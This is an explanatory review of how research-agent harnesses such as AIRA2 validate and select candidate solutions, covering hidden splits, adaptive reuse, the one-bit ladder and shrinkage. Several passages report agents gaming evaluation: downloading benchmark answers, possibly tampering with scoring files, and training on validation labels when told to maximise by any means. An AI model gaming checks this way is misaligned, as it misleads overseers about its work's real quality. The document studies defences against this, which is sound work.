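Before the search begins, AIRA2's harness divides the labelled data at random into three parts. With 10,000 labelled examples, these would be:

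- 8,000 training examples, which the agent receives with their labels
- 1,000 search examples, which the harness uses to score candidates during the search
- 1,000 final-selection examples, which the harness uses to choose the submission after the search has ended

The harness splits the data once and uses the same split for every candidate and every repeat run. The agent never sees the labels of the search or final-selection examples.

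Each of AIRA2's eight workers can use the training examples in any way, including for its own cross-validation. When a worker submits a solution, the harness runs the solution in a separate container (an isolated copy of the software environment) and scores its predictions on the search examples. The worker receives only the score, which the harness also uses to choose parents for later candidates.

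When time runs out, the harness submits the candidate with the highest score on the final-selection examples. It also computes test scores during the run but doesn't pass them to the agents or the search. The researchers use these scores only to work out which candidate an oracle would have picked.

This arrangement would have stopped the chatbot bug described earlier, because the harness ignores what the program reports. It also stops target encoding from leaking validation labels, since the program doesn't have them. But it can't stop an agent from finding labels elsewhere. For example, AIRA2 used the same configuration on AIRS-Bench when it downloaded the answers to the financial questions.

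An agent may also try to tamper with the scoring. *MELD* (2026), which describes a team of research agents, keeps its scoring code outside the agents' workspace and restores the protected files before each scoring, so editing them doesn't affect the score. In its language-modelling task, it also keeps the validation text outside the agents' sandbox, where only the scorer can read it.

*CoMind* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a hidden set before AIRA2 did. A separate agent, the Evaluator, splits the data, gives the coding agents the validation inputs without labels, scores their predictions with the competition's metric and keeps a leaderboard of all attempts. Unlike CoMind, AIRA2 has a second hidden set for choosing the final solution.

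### What happened when AIRA2 lost it

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 without the protocol on the same 30 tasks. The agents made their own splits and reported their own scores, as in the experiments of Toledo and colleagues. These are the mean percentile ranks:

| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
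| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

In their text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues report improvements of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, but they don't explain why these figures differ from those in their table. The table is the better source because it gives the two scores behind each difference. Uneven numbers of runs per task may explain part of the discrepancy. The medal rates with the protocol are consistent with 90 runs, three per task, but those without it are consistent with 101, so some tasks must have had more runs than others. An average over runs would then differ from an average over tasks.

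Either way, the effect is large. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the differences are roughly three times their own standard errors. Most of the difference was already there after three hours, which means that the protocol doesn't only help very long searches. Without it, two extra days brought no improvement at all. (The drop from 56.8 to 56.3 is much too small to count as a decline.)

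At 24 hours, the protocol raised the share of runs with any medal from 46.5% to 57.8%, but the share with a gold medal only from 30.7% to 32.2%. It seems to have mainly helped runs that would otherwise have won nothing. The problem it fixed therefore looks more like an occasional wildly wrong score than constant slight misranking, which should have reduced the number of gold medals too. These rates have standard errors of about 5 points, however, so the pattern could be partly chance.

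With the protocol, AIRA2's submissions were about 4 percentile points below the oracle at 24 hours and slightly closer at 72. There is no oracle score for the version without the protocol, so we can't say exactly how much of the 15-point difference came from the final choice. If that version's pool had been just as good, the final choice would have lowered its result by about 19 points, more than any harness lost in the comparison by Brilliantov and colleagues. But bad scores probably misdirected the search as well.

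The experiment can't show which part of the protocol matters most, because it removed the fixed split, the hidden labels, the external scoring and the separate data for the final choice all at once. The separate data probably contributed little, since choosing on the search data gave nearly the same results. Testing an agent that scores its own candidates on a split fixed by the harness would help separate the effects of the other three. If the agent kept most of the 15 points, the fixed split would be the important part; otherwise it would be the external scoring or the hidden labels.

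Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, provide some evidence that scores from a common hidden set are a good guide during the search. They added Hidden Consistent Evaluation to AIRA-dojo, an agent that searches greedily, and ran it on 20 AIRS-Bench tasks. At each step the agent proposed 15 candidates, of which one joined the search. The final results are on a scale where 0 is the worst score on record and 1 is the best published result:

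| Which of the 15 joined the search | Final result |
|---|---|
| A random one | 0.684 |
| The one with the highest validation score | 0.748 |
| The one with the highest test score | 0.759 |

Selecting candidates by validation score gave 85% of the improvement that selecting by test score gave. Neither method would be practical, because Foster and colleagues didn't count the time needed to run the 14 rejected candidates. They also didn't run the agent with self-reported scores, so the 85% can't be credited to the protocol alone.

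### Three remedies for best-of-N

Brilliantov and colleagues tested three ways of reducing the selection gap in best-of-N. They used GLM 5.2 on 29 tasks, with 12 hours per run.

- **Validation guidelines:** The prompt includes strict rules for validation, meant to prevent leaks.
- **Shared baseline:** The first attempt builds a simple, fast solution whose validation split follows strict rules. Every later attempt starts from that solution's files, but doesn't see the other attempts.
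- **Hidden split:** The harness sets aside validation data by a fixed rule and withholds the labels.

These are the mean percentile ranks, with 95% intervals:

| Remedy | Self-selected | Oracle | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.56 [60.34, 64.63] | 67.99 [66.74, 69.26] | 5.43 [3.68, 7.36] |
| Validation guidelines | 63.74 [59.93, 67.04] | 67.57 [66.23, 68.69] | 3.83 [0.94, 7.26] |
| Shared baseline | 61.24 [58.85, 63.82] | 63.26 [61.28, 65.38] | 2.02 [1.13, 2.90] |
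| Hidden split | 61.55 [59.73, 64.36] | 66.03 [63.38, 68.10] | 4.48 [2.41, 5.94] |

All three remedies reduced the gap, but the submissions got worse with two of them. A remedy helps only if it reduces the gap by more than it lowers the oracle's score. The shared baseline reduced the gap by 3.4 points and the oracle's score by 4.7, so the submissions got 1.3 points worse. With the hidden split, the gap fell by 1.0 and the oracle's score by 2.0.

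Starting every attempt from the same simple solution probably made the candidates more alike, which would lower both the gap and the oracle's score. Separately, the hidden split leaves every candidate with less data to train on.

Only the shared baseline had effects that clearly exceed the noise. It lowered both the gap and the oracle score compared with no remedy, and in both cases the intervals don't overlap. The intervals for the submissions all overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that any remedy made the submissions better or worse. If the runs are independent, the guidelines could have changed the submission's score by anything from about −3 to +5 points, and the hidden split could have changed it by about −4 to +2. The guidelines are easy to add, so they may be worth trying anyway. In a separate test, though, they didn't improve individual attempts, which averaged 54.5 with them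 and 55.2 without.

The hidden split is the most direct test of the idea that best-of-N loses points because its attempts use different splits. Most of the gap remained, so the result supports the idea only weakly. But the gap's interval goes down to 2.4, and the true reduction could be larger. A single hidden split makes scores more comparable, but it may contain fewer examples than the cross-validation an agent would have run on its own, which would make the scores noisier.

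This result conflicts with AIRA2's less than it seems to, because the experiments differed. In best-of-N, a perfect final choice could have gained only 5.4 points, whereas in AIRA2 inaccurate scores can also misdirect the search. AIRA2 also used a different language model and ran on eight processors, which gave it more candidates and so more chances of an inaccurate score. This evidence suggests that a hidden common set is most useful for agents that use scores to guide their search, though neither team compared the two kinds of agent directly.

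### How much data to hold back

AIRA2 holds back a tenth of the labelled data for the search and another tenth for the final choice. The noise in a validation score depends on the number of examples, not the percentage. For a classifier with 85% accuracy, the standard error is 3.6 points with 100 examples, 1.1 points with 1,000 and 0.1 points with 100,000. A tenth of a million labelled examples is therefore more than most choices need. When Chan and colleagues built the test sets for MLE-bench, a tenth of the training data in the New York taxi fare competition would have been 100 times as large as the original test set, so they kept the original ratio of test to training data instead.

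Setting up a hidden set is harder when the dataset is small. *Strategist* (2026), which describes a system for improving language models' reasoning, divides 300 development questions into training, validation and hidden sets of 100 each. The agent sees everything in the training set, only average scores from the validation set, and nothing from the hidden set. The final choice uses the validation and hidden sets together, which reduces the standard error at 85% accuracy from 3.6 percentage points to 2.5. However, the validation scores have already influenced the search.

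Training the same program on half of the training set and then on all of it gives an estimate of how much the held-back data would have improved the score. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 examples are held back, and going from 4,000 to 8,000 training examples adds 1 point. If every doubling adds about as much, going from 8,000 to 10,000 would add 0.3 points. Better selection has to gain at least that much to make up for holding back the 2,000 examples.

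### Random, grouped or time-based splits

The validation data should differ from the training data in the same way as the test data does. If the test set contains new patients, the harness should hold back whole patients. If it covers a later period, the harness should hold back the most recent part of the labelled data. A random split is right only if the test examples are themselves a random sample from the same source as the labelled data.

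AIRA2 splits the data at random in every task. When the test set contains only new patients, the candidates' validation scores will be comparable with each other but misleading about test performance, and hiding the validation labels doesn't fix this.

*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) splits its programming problems by date. Its agents develop ways of training language models, and can test them on 439 problems dated from May 2023 to March 2024. The paper reserves another 441 problems, dated from April 2024 to January 2025, for the final evaluation.

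Overlaps between the test set and the other data can be easy to miss. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), 26.7% of the galaxies in one test set also appeared in the training or validation data because the original sources overlapped. Excluding those galaxies made no meaningful difference to the results, but the researchers had to check to know that. An agent usually has the test inputs, so it can look for shared identifiers, places or dates before anyone chooses a split.

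Someone still has to choose the rule for splitting the data. Brilliantov and colleagues took theirs from MLE-bench's data-preparation scripts, which wouldn't exist for a new task. They therefore describe their hidden split as an upper limit on what splitting the data in advance can achieve, and say that it would need human intervention in practice. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also needed some human work to set up each task, but expect agents to take it over. CoMind's Evaluator already makes its own splits. A person should probably still check them, because a mistake in a shared split affects every candidate.

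### One split or several folds

Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, derive how noisy different schemes are on large datasets. Their formulas give these values:

| Scheme | Variance of the noise, relative to cross-validation | Training runs per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One split, 10% held back | 10 | 1 |
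| One split, 20% held back | 5 | 1 |
| Five random splits, 20% held back each time | 1.8 | 5 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 1 | 5 |

Five-fold cross-validation makes the best use of the data, but it's awkward to combine with hidden labels. Each example is training data in four of the five folds, so the harness can't just give the agent one training file and get back a model. It has to run the candidate's whole program five times, with different training labels each time, and the agent has to write that program without seeing all the labels. This is also slow. AIRA2 lets a single run take up to nine hours, so five runs could take almost two days. Cross-validation is worth using when the dataset is small and the model trains quickly. Otherwise, a single split is more practical.

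Nagler and colleagues also question the usual advice to use the same split for every candidate. When they tuned models' settings, drawing a new random split for each configuration often led to a better final model. The benefit was largest with a single held-back set, which often became competitive with cross-validation while using less computation. Their theory predicts almost no effect for cross-validation.

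Redrawing the validation split for each candidate can improve selection. This is surprising because candidates scored on the same split share some of its luck, which tends to cancel out when they are compared. But it cancels fully only if it affects all candidates equally. An unlucky split can lower the scores of the best configuration and all its near-copies while raising others, and a fixed split repeats that error every time. With new splits, one of the near-copies will probably score better. According to Nagler and colleagues, redrawing helps when many configurations are almost as good as the best and their errors are not too strongly correlated. It hurts when the noise moves all scores up or down together.

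In these experiments, the same code made every split and computed every score, and only the choice of examples changed, so the finding doesn't justify letting agents design their own validation. A fixed split is also safer than redrawing when candidates build on earlier ones. With redrawing, a candidate that inherits a trained model from its parent might be validated on examples that model was trained on.

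Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame AIRA2's poor results without the protocol on lucky splits as well as faulty scores. But if new random splits can be harmless or even helpful, the faulty scores and inconsistent methods may have been the bigger problem.

### Retraining on all the data

Once the harness has chosen a winner, it no longer needs the held-back labels for validation, so it can rerun the winning program on all the labelled data. This would give AIRA2 25% more training examples, but AIRA2 submits the model trained on 80% of the data, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't report what retraining would have gained. *DiscoveryAgent* retrains where necessary, keeping the inputs, the type of model and the training procedure unchanged.

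The main risk of retraining on every labelled example is that none remain to validate the new model. An unlucky random seed may make it worse than the original, or the program may fail on the larger dataset. A program that uses validation data to decide when to stop training also needs a new rule, such as repeating the number of steps that worked before. The harness should keep the original model and compare the two models' predictions on the test inputs. If the predictions differ much more than they normally would between two training runs with different seeds, submitting the original is safer.

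Retraining makes most sense when data is scarce, the program gives similar results with different seeds, and there is enough time left for another full run. If the winner has been evaluated with five-fold cross-validation, the harness can instead average the predictions of its five models. Together they were trained on all the labelled data, and each already has a validation score.

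## Reusing the same validation set through a long search

An agent that never sees the validation labels still learns something about them from every score it receives. It keeps changes that raise the score and drops those that lower it, and some of the changes it keeps will help only on the validation examples. After many rounds, the candidates may fit those examples in ways that don't carry over to new data, even though no program trained on the validation set. This is *adaptive reuse*, in which the results of earlier tests on a dataset shape what the agent tests on it next.

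Adaptive reuse, where the agent uses earlier scores to build later candidates, can inflate the validation score far more than picking the best of many independent candidates. Suppose a validation set has 1,000 photographs, each of a cat or a dog, and an agent guesses each answer by tossing a coin. Any such answer set has a true accuracy of 50%. If the agent makes 100 answer sets and picks the one with the highest score, that score will be about 54%. The agent could instead reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote of all 100 sets on each photograph. The vote will score about 60%. With 1,000 answer sets, the best one scores about 55% and the vote about 79%, though both still have a true accuracy of 50%.

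No sensible agent guesses at random, but a search that keeps combining whatever scored well could do something similar by accident.

### Two explanations for AIDE's plateau

Toledo and colleagues worked out how AIDE would have done if it had stopped at any given moment in a 24-hour run. They plotted two medal rates, one based on the validation scores the agent reported and one based on the test scores, averaged over 20 runs of each task. The validation curve rises for the whole 24 hours, while the test curve levels off and dips slightly. Toledo and colleagues suggest that the agent is overfitting and that this may fundamentally limit its performance.

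The widening distance between the curves is weak evidence for that, because the winner's validation score becomes more inflated as the pool grows even if no score influences a later candidate. The flat test curve is more worrying, since luck alone shouldn't make the submission worse as the pool grows. But AIDE may have stopped finding better solutions. Toledo and colleagues also ran their own agents for up to five days and report that these kept improving after the first 24 hours, so a long search doesn't have to plateau.

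Hambardzumyan and colleagues have another explanation. In AIDE's set-up, each program makes its own validation split and reports its own score. The longer the search runs, the more likely it is that some candidate takes and keeps the lead because of a lucky split or a faulty score. That would produce the same two curves even if no candidate had adapted to the validation examples.

When AIRA2 ran with self-reported scores, its test results peaked early and then declined slightly. With Hidden Consistent Evaluation, the results kept improving for 72 hours.

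AIRA2's two hidden sets, one for guiding the search and one for the final choice, allow a more direct check for overfitting. Test results rose steadily whichever set was used to choose the submission, and the difference between the two was marginal. If the candidates had overfitted to the search set, choosing by it should have produced worse and worse submissions, and choosing by the unseen set should have been clearly better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from inconsistent evaluation, not from memorising the data. They add that real overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute.

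This is good evidence that AIRA2 didn't overfit much to its search examples, but weaker evidence about what went wrong in AIDE. Previously, the agents had the validation labels in their workspace, and the new protocol removed them at the same time as it fixed the scoring. AIDE's programs could have used the labels to choose checkpoints or ensemble weights, for example. So the overfitting may have been real, and hiding the labels may have stopped it.

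One could settle this by rescoring the candidates from an old run with correct code, both on their original validation examples and on fresh ones. If a candidate's high score disappears on its original examples, the scoring was faulty. If the score stays high there but drops on fresh examples, the candidate was overfitted or lucky. A drop that grows over the run by more than expected from luck would point to overfitting.

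The caveat about compute matters because AIRA2 didn't reuse its search examples very heavily. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an ordinary agent with one processor evaluates about one to 20 candidates a day on tasks with long training times. At eight times that rate, a three-day run would produce at most about 480 scores.

### Limiting what the agent can learn

The coin-tossing agent could exploit its validation set because it received a precise score for every set of answers. In general, the amount of information the final candidate could contain about the validation data limits how misleading its validation score can be.

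Suppose that the final candidate has to match one of $M$ descriptions, and that someone fixed the list of possible descriptions before looking at the validation data. A description is anything that determines the candidate without another look at that data, such as a written recipe for training it. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the validation score of every candidate on the list is within

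$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score. Here $n$ is the number of validation examples, $\delta$ is the risk that the guarantee fails, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The score has to be an average over independent examples that each count between 0 and 1, as accuracy does.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one candidate fixed in advance has an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For $M$ candidates, the chance that at least one has such an error is at most $M$ times this bound, or $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the formula. Since the formula covers every candidate on the list at once, the agent can use the validation data in any way to choose among them.

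With 5,000 examples and a 5% risk, the limit is 1.9 points for a single description, 3.3 points for a thousand and 4.2 points for a million. The number of descriptions matters little until it becomes enormous, as it does when an agent sees exact scores. Accuracy on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 different values, so 50 scores can form $5{,}001^{50}$ different sequences. Each sequence could lead the agent to a different final candidate, which raises the limit to 21 points. This is a worst case, but it allows a lot of overfitting.

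### The one-bit ladder

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, keep $M$ small by replacing the score with a single bit. Their *ladder* works like this:

1. The agent submits a candidate.
2. The harness scores it on the hidden validation set but keeps the score to itself.
3. If the candidate beats the best score so far, the harness makes it the new leader and replies "improved". Otherwise it replies "not improved".
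4. The run ends after a fixed number of submissions or a fixed number of improvements, whichever comes first.

One way to count the possible leaders is to imagine feeding the agent a made-up list of replies, regardless of how good its candidates are. If the training data and the agent's random seeds are fixed, the agent will react to that list in exactly one way. Each list therefore leads to one particular candidate, whatever the validation data. The replies in a real run match one of these lists, so the run's leader is one of these candidates.

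When the agent makes its $j$-th improvement, all it has learned is which of its submissions were improvements. The first submission always is, because it has nothing to beat. The other $j-1$ improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining submissions, so with at most $T$ submissions there are

$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

possible leaders. Bertran and colleagues allow 50 submissions and seven improvements, and divide the 5% risk equally among the seven leaders. With 5,000 validation examples, putting $N_j$ and a risk of 0.05/7 into the formula gives these limits:

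| Improvement | Possible leaders | Validation accuracy is within |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 4.5 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

For classification, Bertran and colleagues also use a sharper inequality that accounts for the smaller chance variation in accuracies near 100%. The last leader on CIFAR-10 had a validation accuracy of about 94%, and the sharper inequality bounds its true accuracy to at most 2.5 points lower or 2.0 points higher, instead of 4.7 points either way.

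The harness has to fix both limits before the run. If someone picks them afterwards to get a narrower range, the guarantee no longer holds. The cap on improvements is essential because an agent can learn a lot from one-bit replies. Suppose it has the cat and dog photographs without their labels and changes its answer for one photograph at a time. A reply of "improved" means that the new answer is right, and "not improved" means that the old one was. After about 1,000 submissions, the agent would know every label. About half the changes would be improvements, so a cap of seven would end the run after roughly a dozen submissions.

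Even with the cap, the ladder protects against large false gains better than small ones, because a range of 4.7 points is often wider than the differences between the best candidates. The guarantee also covers only the candidates that took the lead, and the harness may have rejected a better one.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards in 2015. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best, and it rounds that score. The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues published the same year, compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, which reveals very little about the held-out examples. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The reusable holdout helps less with models that can memorise their training data, because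 their two scores will nearly always differ.

### Can a short summary reproduce the result?

Bertran and colleagues tested whether agents overfit in practice when they reuse a validation set. They ran Claude Opus on eight datasets: census records, simulated gene data, film reviews, two sets of photographs to classify, and one each for image generation, language modelling and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The validation set for language modelling had five million tokens (words or parts of words), and the others had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples each.

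For up to several hundred rounds, an *explorer* agent trained models, received a validation score for each and decided what to try next. It was prompted to try a range of approaches and choose between them using the metric. It never saw the examples in the validation set or in a separate holdout set. On all eight datasets, its holdout scores stayed close to its validation scores throughout.

Bertran and colleagues suspect that this happens because good machine-learning strategies are easy to describe. An explorer may see hundreds of scores, but its final strategy is mostly a list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a batch size. If a few words are enough to pass on the strategy, the final model can't depend on many peculiarities of the validation set.

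They tested this each of the 41 times an explorer reached a new best score. A second agent read the explorer's notes and code and wrote a summary of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then had to build the model from the summary and the training data, without the explorer's code or notes or any validation data. It matched the explorer in 38 of the 41 cases. The three failures were on the photograph tasks, where the summaries left out too much detail. Summaries of 64 tokens did no better.

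The fresh agents needed the summaries; with a blank one, they did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. In the language-modelling task, the explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices. Fresh agents could reproduce its result from a 16-token summary, but did much worse with an eight-token one, which left out the batch size and other important settings.

The experiment is less precise than 38 matches out of 41 might suggest, because Bertran and colleagues count a match if the explorer's result is no more than 5% better than the fresh agent's in relative terms. If the explorer reached 94% accuracy, a fresh agent would need only 89.5% to match it. Most of the explorer's progress was therefore easy to describe, but its last few points could still have come from fitting the validation examples. The holdout scores are better evidence against this kind of overfitting.

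The formal guarantee for a short summary is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the limit for a 32-token summary is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is loose because it counts every possible string of tokens, including meaningless ones. The guarantee also applies only to the fresh agent's model, not to the explorer's.

They also repeated the search three times per dataset with the one-bit ladder in place of scores. On all eight datasets, these agents matched or slightly outperformed the agents that had received full scores, as measured on the holdout data. For the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, well within the guaranteed range each time.

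So the agents apparently made little use of the exact scores. Bertran and colleagues think they were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, where the better one wins by a clear margin. One-bit feedback might hurt more in the late stages of a competition, when improvements are only tenths of a point. It would also need some adapting for evolutionary or tree search, where the harness uses exact scores to choose which candidates to develop. Those choices pass on information about the validation set even if the agent never sees a score.

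### What happened when people reused test sets

Kaggle competitions offer a much larger record of reuse. Participants can use their scores on the public part of the test set to adjust their models, but the final ranking is based on the private part. If they overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They found little sign of overfitting, even in competitions with as many as 35,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the four largest competitions scored by accuracy. Among the top 10% of submissions, public and private accuracy were nearly the same in two of these. In the other two they differed by about 1 point, and in one of those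 the public score was the lower one.

Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger differences, but Roelofs and colleagues don't count them as adaptive overfitting. In one, the public and private examples weren't random samples from the same source. The other four had little test data. One of these had only 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, though they say a firm recommendation would need broader study.

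The results don't rule out mild overfitting. In most of the four largest competitions, public and private scores differed more often than a simple model of chance predicts, most noticeably among the top submissions. But with test sets this large, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

An individual Kaggle team reuses the data about as much as Bertran and colleagues' explorers did. Five submissions a day for three months add up to about 450, and the explorers ran for several hundred rounds.

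Even without overfitting, the candidate with the highest score may not be the best. Roelofs and colleagues point out that when many submissions have nearly the same public score, small random differences can greatly change their final ranking. The same applies to an agent's pool of candidates. AIRA2 showed hardly any overfitting to its search examples but still fell short of its oracle.

### When reuse did harm

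Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their agents overfit. They put the validation examples and labels in the explorer's workspace and told it to maximise validation accuracy by any means. For some tasks they also added wrong labels or used smaller validation sets, cutting the one for CIFAR-10 from 5,000 images to 200.

The agents soon started training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Bertran and colleagues then gave fresh agents summaries of up to 128 tokens. At each of those 38 checkpoints, and at six of the other 64, the fresh agents failed to reproduce the validation result.

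Failure to reproduce is therefore a good sign of this kind of cheating, which is the easiest kind to catch this way, because a fresh agent without the validation examples can't train on them, regardless of what is in the summary. The test doesn't rule out smaller effects, though. A candidate with 90% validation accuracy and 82% holdout accuracy would still count as honest, although a difference of 8 points could easily put the wrong candidate first.

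In three of the eight tasks, Bertran and colleagues changed only the prompt and the access to the data, and the agents still trained on the validation examples, so this behaviour doesn't require a small validation set. But the aggressive prompt and the access always came together, so it's unclear whether access alone would have been enough. This uncertainty matters for agents such as AIDE, which always have the labels because they make their own validation splits. The reassuring results from hidden validation sets may not apply to them.

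A small validation set leaves more room for overfitting, even if the agent can't see its labels. With 200 examples instead of 5,000, the ladder's limit for the seventh leader would be 23.5 points instead of 4.7.

Reusing the validation set also stops the agent from learning anything new. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had agents write programs that play a dungeon game, with a set of game seeds for validation. They paused each session partway through and continued it in two copies, one with the same validation seeds and the other with new ones.

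With Claude Fable 5, the copy with new seeds produced the better program in all nine pairs that finished, by an average of 12.4 percentage points on a hidden test (95% interval 4.6 to 20.1). Three more pairs didn't finish. Two other models showed no clear effect. One was already near the maximum score when the sessions split, and several copies of the other never used the validation seeds.

This benefit may not have come from avoiding overfitting. The scores that agents measured during development were too low about as often as they were too high compared with the hidden test, so the old seeds didn't consistently inflate scores. New seeds may have helped by exposing new weaknesses for the agents to fix. The game is also deterministic, so rerunning an unchanged program on an old seed always gives the same result. Even so, in 65 of the 91 dungeon-game sessions that the agents ended themselves,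 their final check used only seeds they had already tried.

Reuse was mostly harmless when the validation set had thousands of independent examples from the same source as the test set, and when people or agents received only a score or a single bit for each attempt. It did the most harm when agents could train on the validation examples. The number of attempts seems to matter less, at least up to several hundred. A harness can therefore reuse a large hidden set for a day's search with little risk, but if the set has only a few hundred examples, the harness should limit the feedback or add new data during the search.

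## Picking the final solution and checking it

When the search ends, the agent has a pool of scored candidates and can usually submit only one. Some selection rules use only the scores it already has. Others need more training runs, or labelled data that the harness has kept back for selection.

### The highest score

Submitting the candidate with the highest validation score is hard to beat when the same code has scored every candidate on the same several thousand examples. It works less well when agents score their own work. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 895 solutions that two agents had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks and compared them in 18,438 pairs, leaving out pairs that were nearly tied. The solution with the better validation score also had the better test score in 72.2% of the pairs.

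In the normal model of quality and luck, a score whose correlation with quality is $\rho$ ranks a random pair correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

so 72.2% corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.64. Self-selection would then recover about 64% of the headroom, which is not far from the 57% for best-of-N in the experiments of Brilliantov and colleagues. (Leaving out the close pairs makes ranking look easier, so the true figure is probably a little lower.)

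### Shrinking scores towards the pool mean

A high score deserves less trust if it is noisy. *Shrinkage* pulls each score towards the pool mean $\mu$, and pulls noisier scores further. If candidate $i$ has score $V_i$ and noise $\sigma_i$, the earlier formula for its expected quality becomes

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(V_i-\mu)$$

In a pool with a mean of 83 and a $\sigma_T$ of 1, a candidate that scores 85 with noise of 0.5 keeps 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of its 2-point lead over the mean, so its estimate shrinks to 84.6. A candidate that scores 86 with noise of 2 keeps only 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of its 3-point lead, so its estimate shrinks to 83.6. The first candidate is chosen because it has the higher estimate despite its lower score, and in this model it is the better one about 84% of the time.

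If both candidates had noise of 2, their scores would shrink to 83.4 and 83.6 and stay in the same order. When noise is equal, shrinkage multiplies every lead by the same factor, so it changes the order only when noise differs between candidates. Even with equal noise, it gives a more realistic forecast of the winner's test score.

A candidate's score is noisier if it comes from fewer validation examples, or from one fold instead of five. In the earlier pool, where one candidate in 20 was scored on only 50 examples, picking the highest score gained about 0.9 points over a random pick with 20 candidates and only 0.5 with 200. Picking the highest shrunk score would gain about 1.2 points with 20 candidates and 1.8 with 200, because the noisy candidates would hardly ever be picked.

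Shrinkage corrects for luck but not for mistakes. A leaked label can add several points to a score without making it noisier, so the faulty candidate stays on top. The formula also assumes one mean for the whole pool. If the neural networks in a pool average 86 and the linear models 82, each score should shrink towards its own group's mean, which can change the ranking even when all the scores are equally noisy.

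### The simplest candidate within one standard error

Under the *one-standard-error rule*, one finds the best score and its standard error, then chooses the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best, even if another model scores higher. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the rule and credits it to a 1984 book by Breiman and colleagues.

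There is no deep reason for using one standard error. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) uses the rule to choose between two ways of estimating causal effects and calls the threshold a convention, like the 5% significance level. (A one-sided test at that level would correspond to a threshold of about 1.6 standard errors.)

The original rule uses the standard error of the best candidate's score. Candidates scored on the same data have largely the same random errors, so the rule often accepts a model that is too simple. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from nuclear physics, where the task was to determine how many peaks, called resonances, a set of measurements contains. The original rule chose models with far too few resonances. A modified rule that accounts for the correlation between models came very close to the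 true number.

*Identifying and Fitting Eclipse Maps of Exoplanets with Cross-Validation* (2024) calculates the standard error of the difference between two models' scores across the folds, and chooses the simpler model if the difference is within that error. In the paired comparison of candidates C and D, C led by 0.7 points, which is within the standard error of 0.85, so this rule would choose the simpler candidate. That is the better choice only if D is simpler, because D scores 1.2 points higher on the test.

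The rule therefore helps only to the extent that simplicity predicts quality. Suppose it doesn't predict quality at all, and $\sigma_T$ and the standard error of the difference are both 1 point. Choosing a simpler candidate that scores 1 point lower then means a true score that is 0.67 points lower on average.

Simplicity seems to be a poor guide for choosing between whole programs written by agents. Zheng and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of each solution and tested the rule that the more complex one is better. The rule was right in 50.8% of pairs, so the opposite rule would have been right in about 49%. Simplicity might still help to separate a few top scorers, since their scores are the most likely to be inflated. But it makes more sense to count how many choices the agent made using the validation data than how many lines of code it wrote.

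### Re-scoring a shortlist

The top candidates may have nearly identical scores. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents improved other agents over several rounds and submitted the version that solved the most cases in a development set of 10 to 50. Across 25 runs, the chosen version beat the starting version by 13.1 points on the development cases but by only 1.8 on held-out ones. In 19 runs, it led the runner-up by at most one development case, including eight exact ties. Nine runs ended with a gain on the development cases and a loss on the held-out ones.

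An agent can re-score its top few candidates on fresh examples. In the earlier model with 20 candidates and 1,000 validation examples, self-selection fell 0.63 points short of the oracle. Scoring every candidate on another 1,000 examples and averaging each candidate's two scores would reduce the gap to 0.41. Re-scoring only the top five would do nearly as well, because the eventual winner is nearly always among them.

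Averaging each candidate's first and fresh scores makes sense if both are equally trustworthy. If the candidates computed the first scores themselves, or trained on the examples used to compute them, the selection should be based only on the fresh scores.

If an agent re-scores its shortlist on fresh data and then revises the winner because the result was poor, it can't use the same examples for another independent check. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* counts held-out results that guide a later revision as feedback, and requires new held-out data for the revised solution.

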